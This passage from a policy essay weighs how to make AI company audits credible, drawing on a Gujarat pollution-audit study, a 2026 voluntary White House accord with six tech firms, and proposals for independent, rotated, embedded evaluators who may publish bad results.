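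Gujarat, however, already had compulsory audits and certified auditors when 29% of its audits were false. Someone who receives an audit report under either state's approach should find out who chose and paid the auditor, and whether anyone rechecked a random part of the work. A registry would be more useful if it also recorded which reports later turned out to be wrong. Customers would then have the track record Goldman recommends, and auditors would have more to lose from a wrong report.

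In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does badly on the fifth question. Ignoring the auditor would not itself be illegal, although a company that misled its customers might face action under other laws. Using an external auditor also only partly answers the third question, because the auditor can still depend on the company for next year's fee.

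Evaluators who work inside the laboratories could get much better access than visiting auditors, who see what the company has prepared for the visit. Someone who is there every day could see failed tests, arguments among the staff and models that the company never releases, if the company's terms allow it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

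The same closeness could weaken the evaluators' independence. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging because auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, whereas an embedded evaluator might share an office with the staff for months and hope to work for the company later.

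Several parts of the Gujarat system could carry over. An independent fund could pay the evaluators, assign them to companies, and rotate them regularly. A second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests without warning. The evaluators would also need the right to publish bad results without the company's permission, because customers who see only good results can't tell whether an evaluator is careful or beholden to the company.
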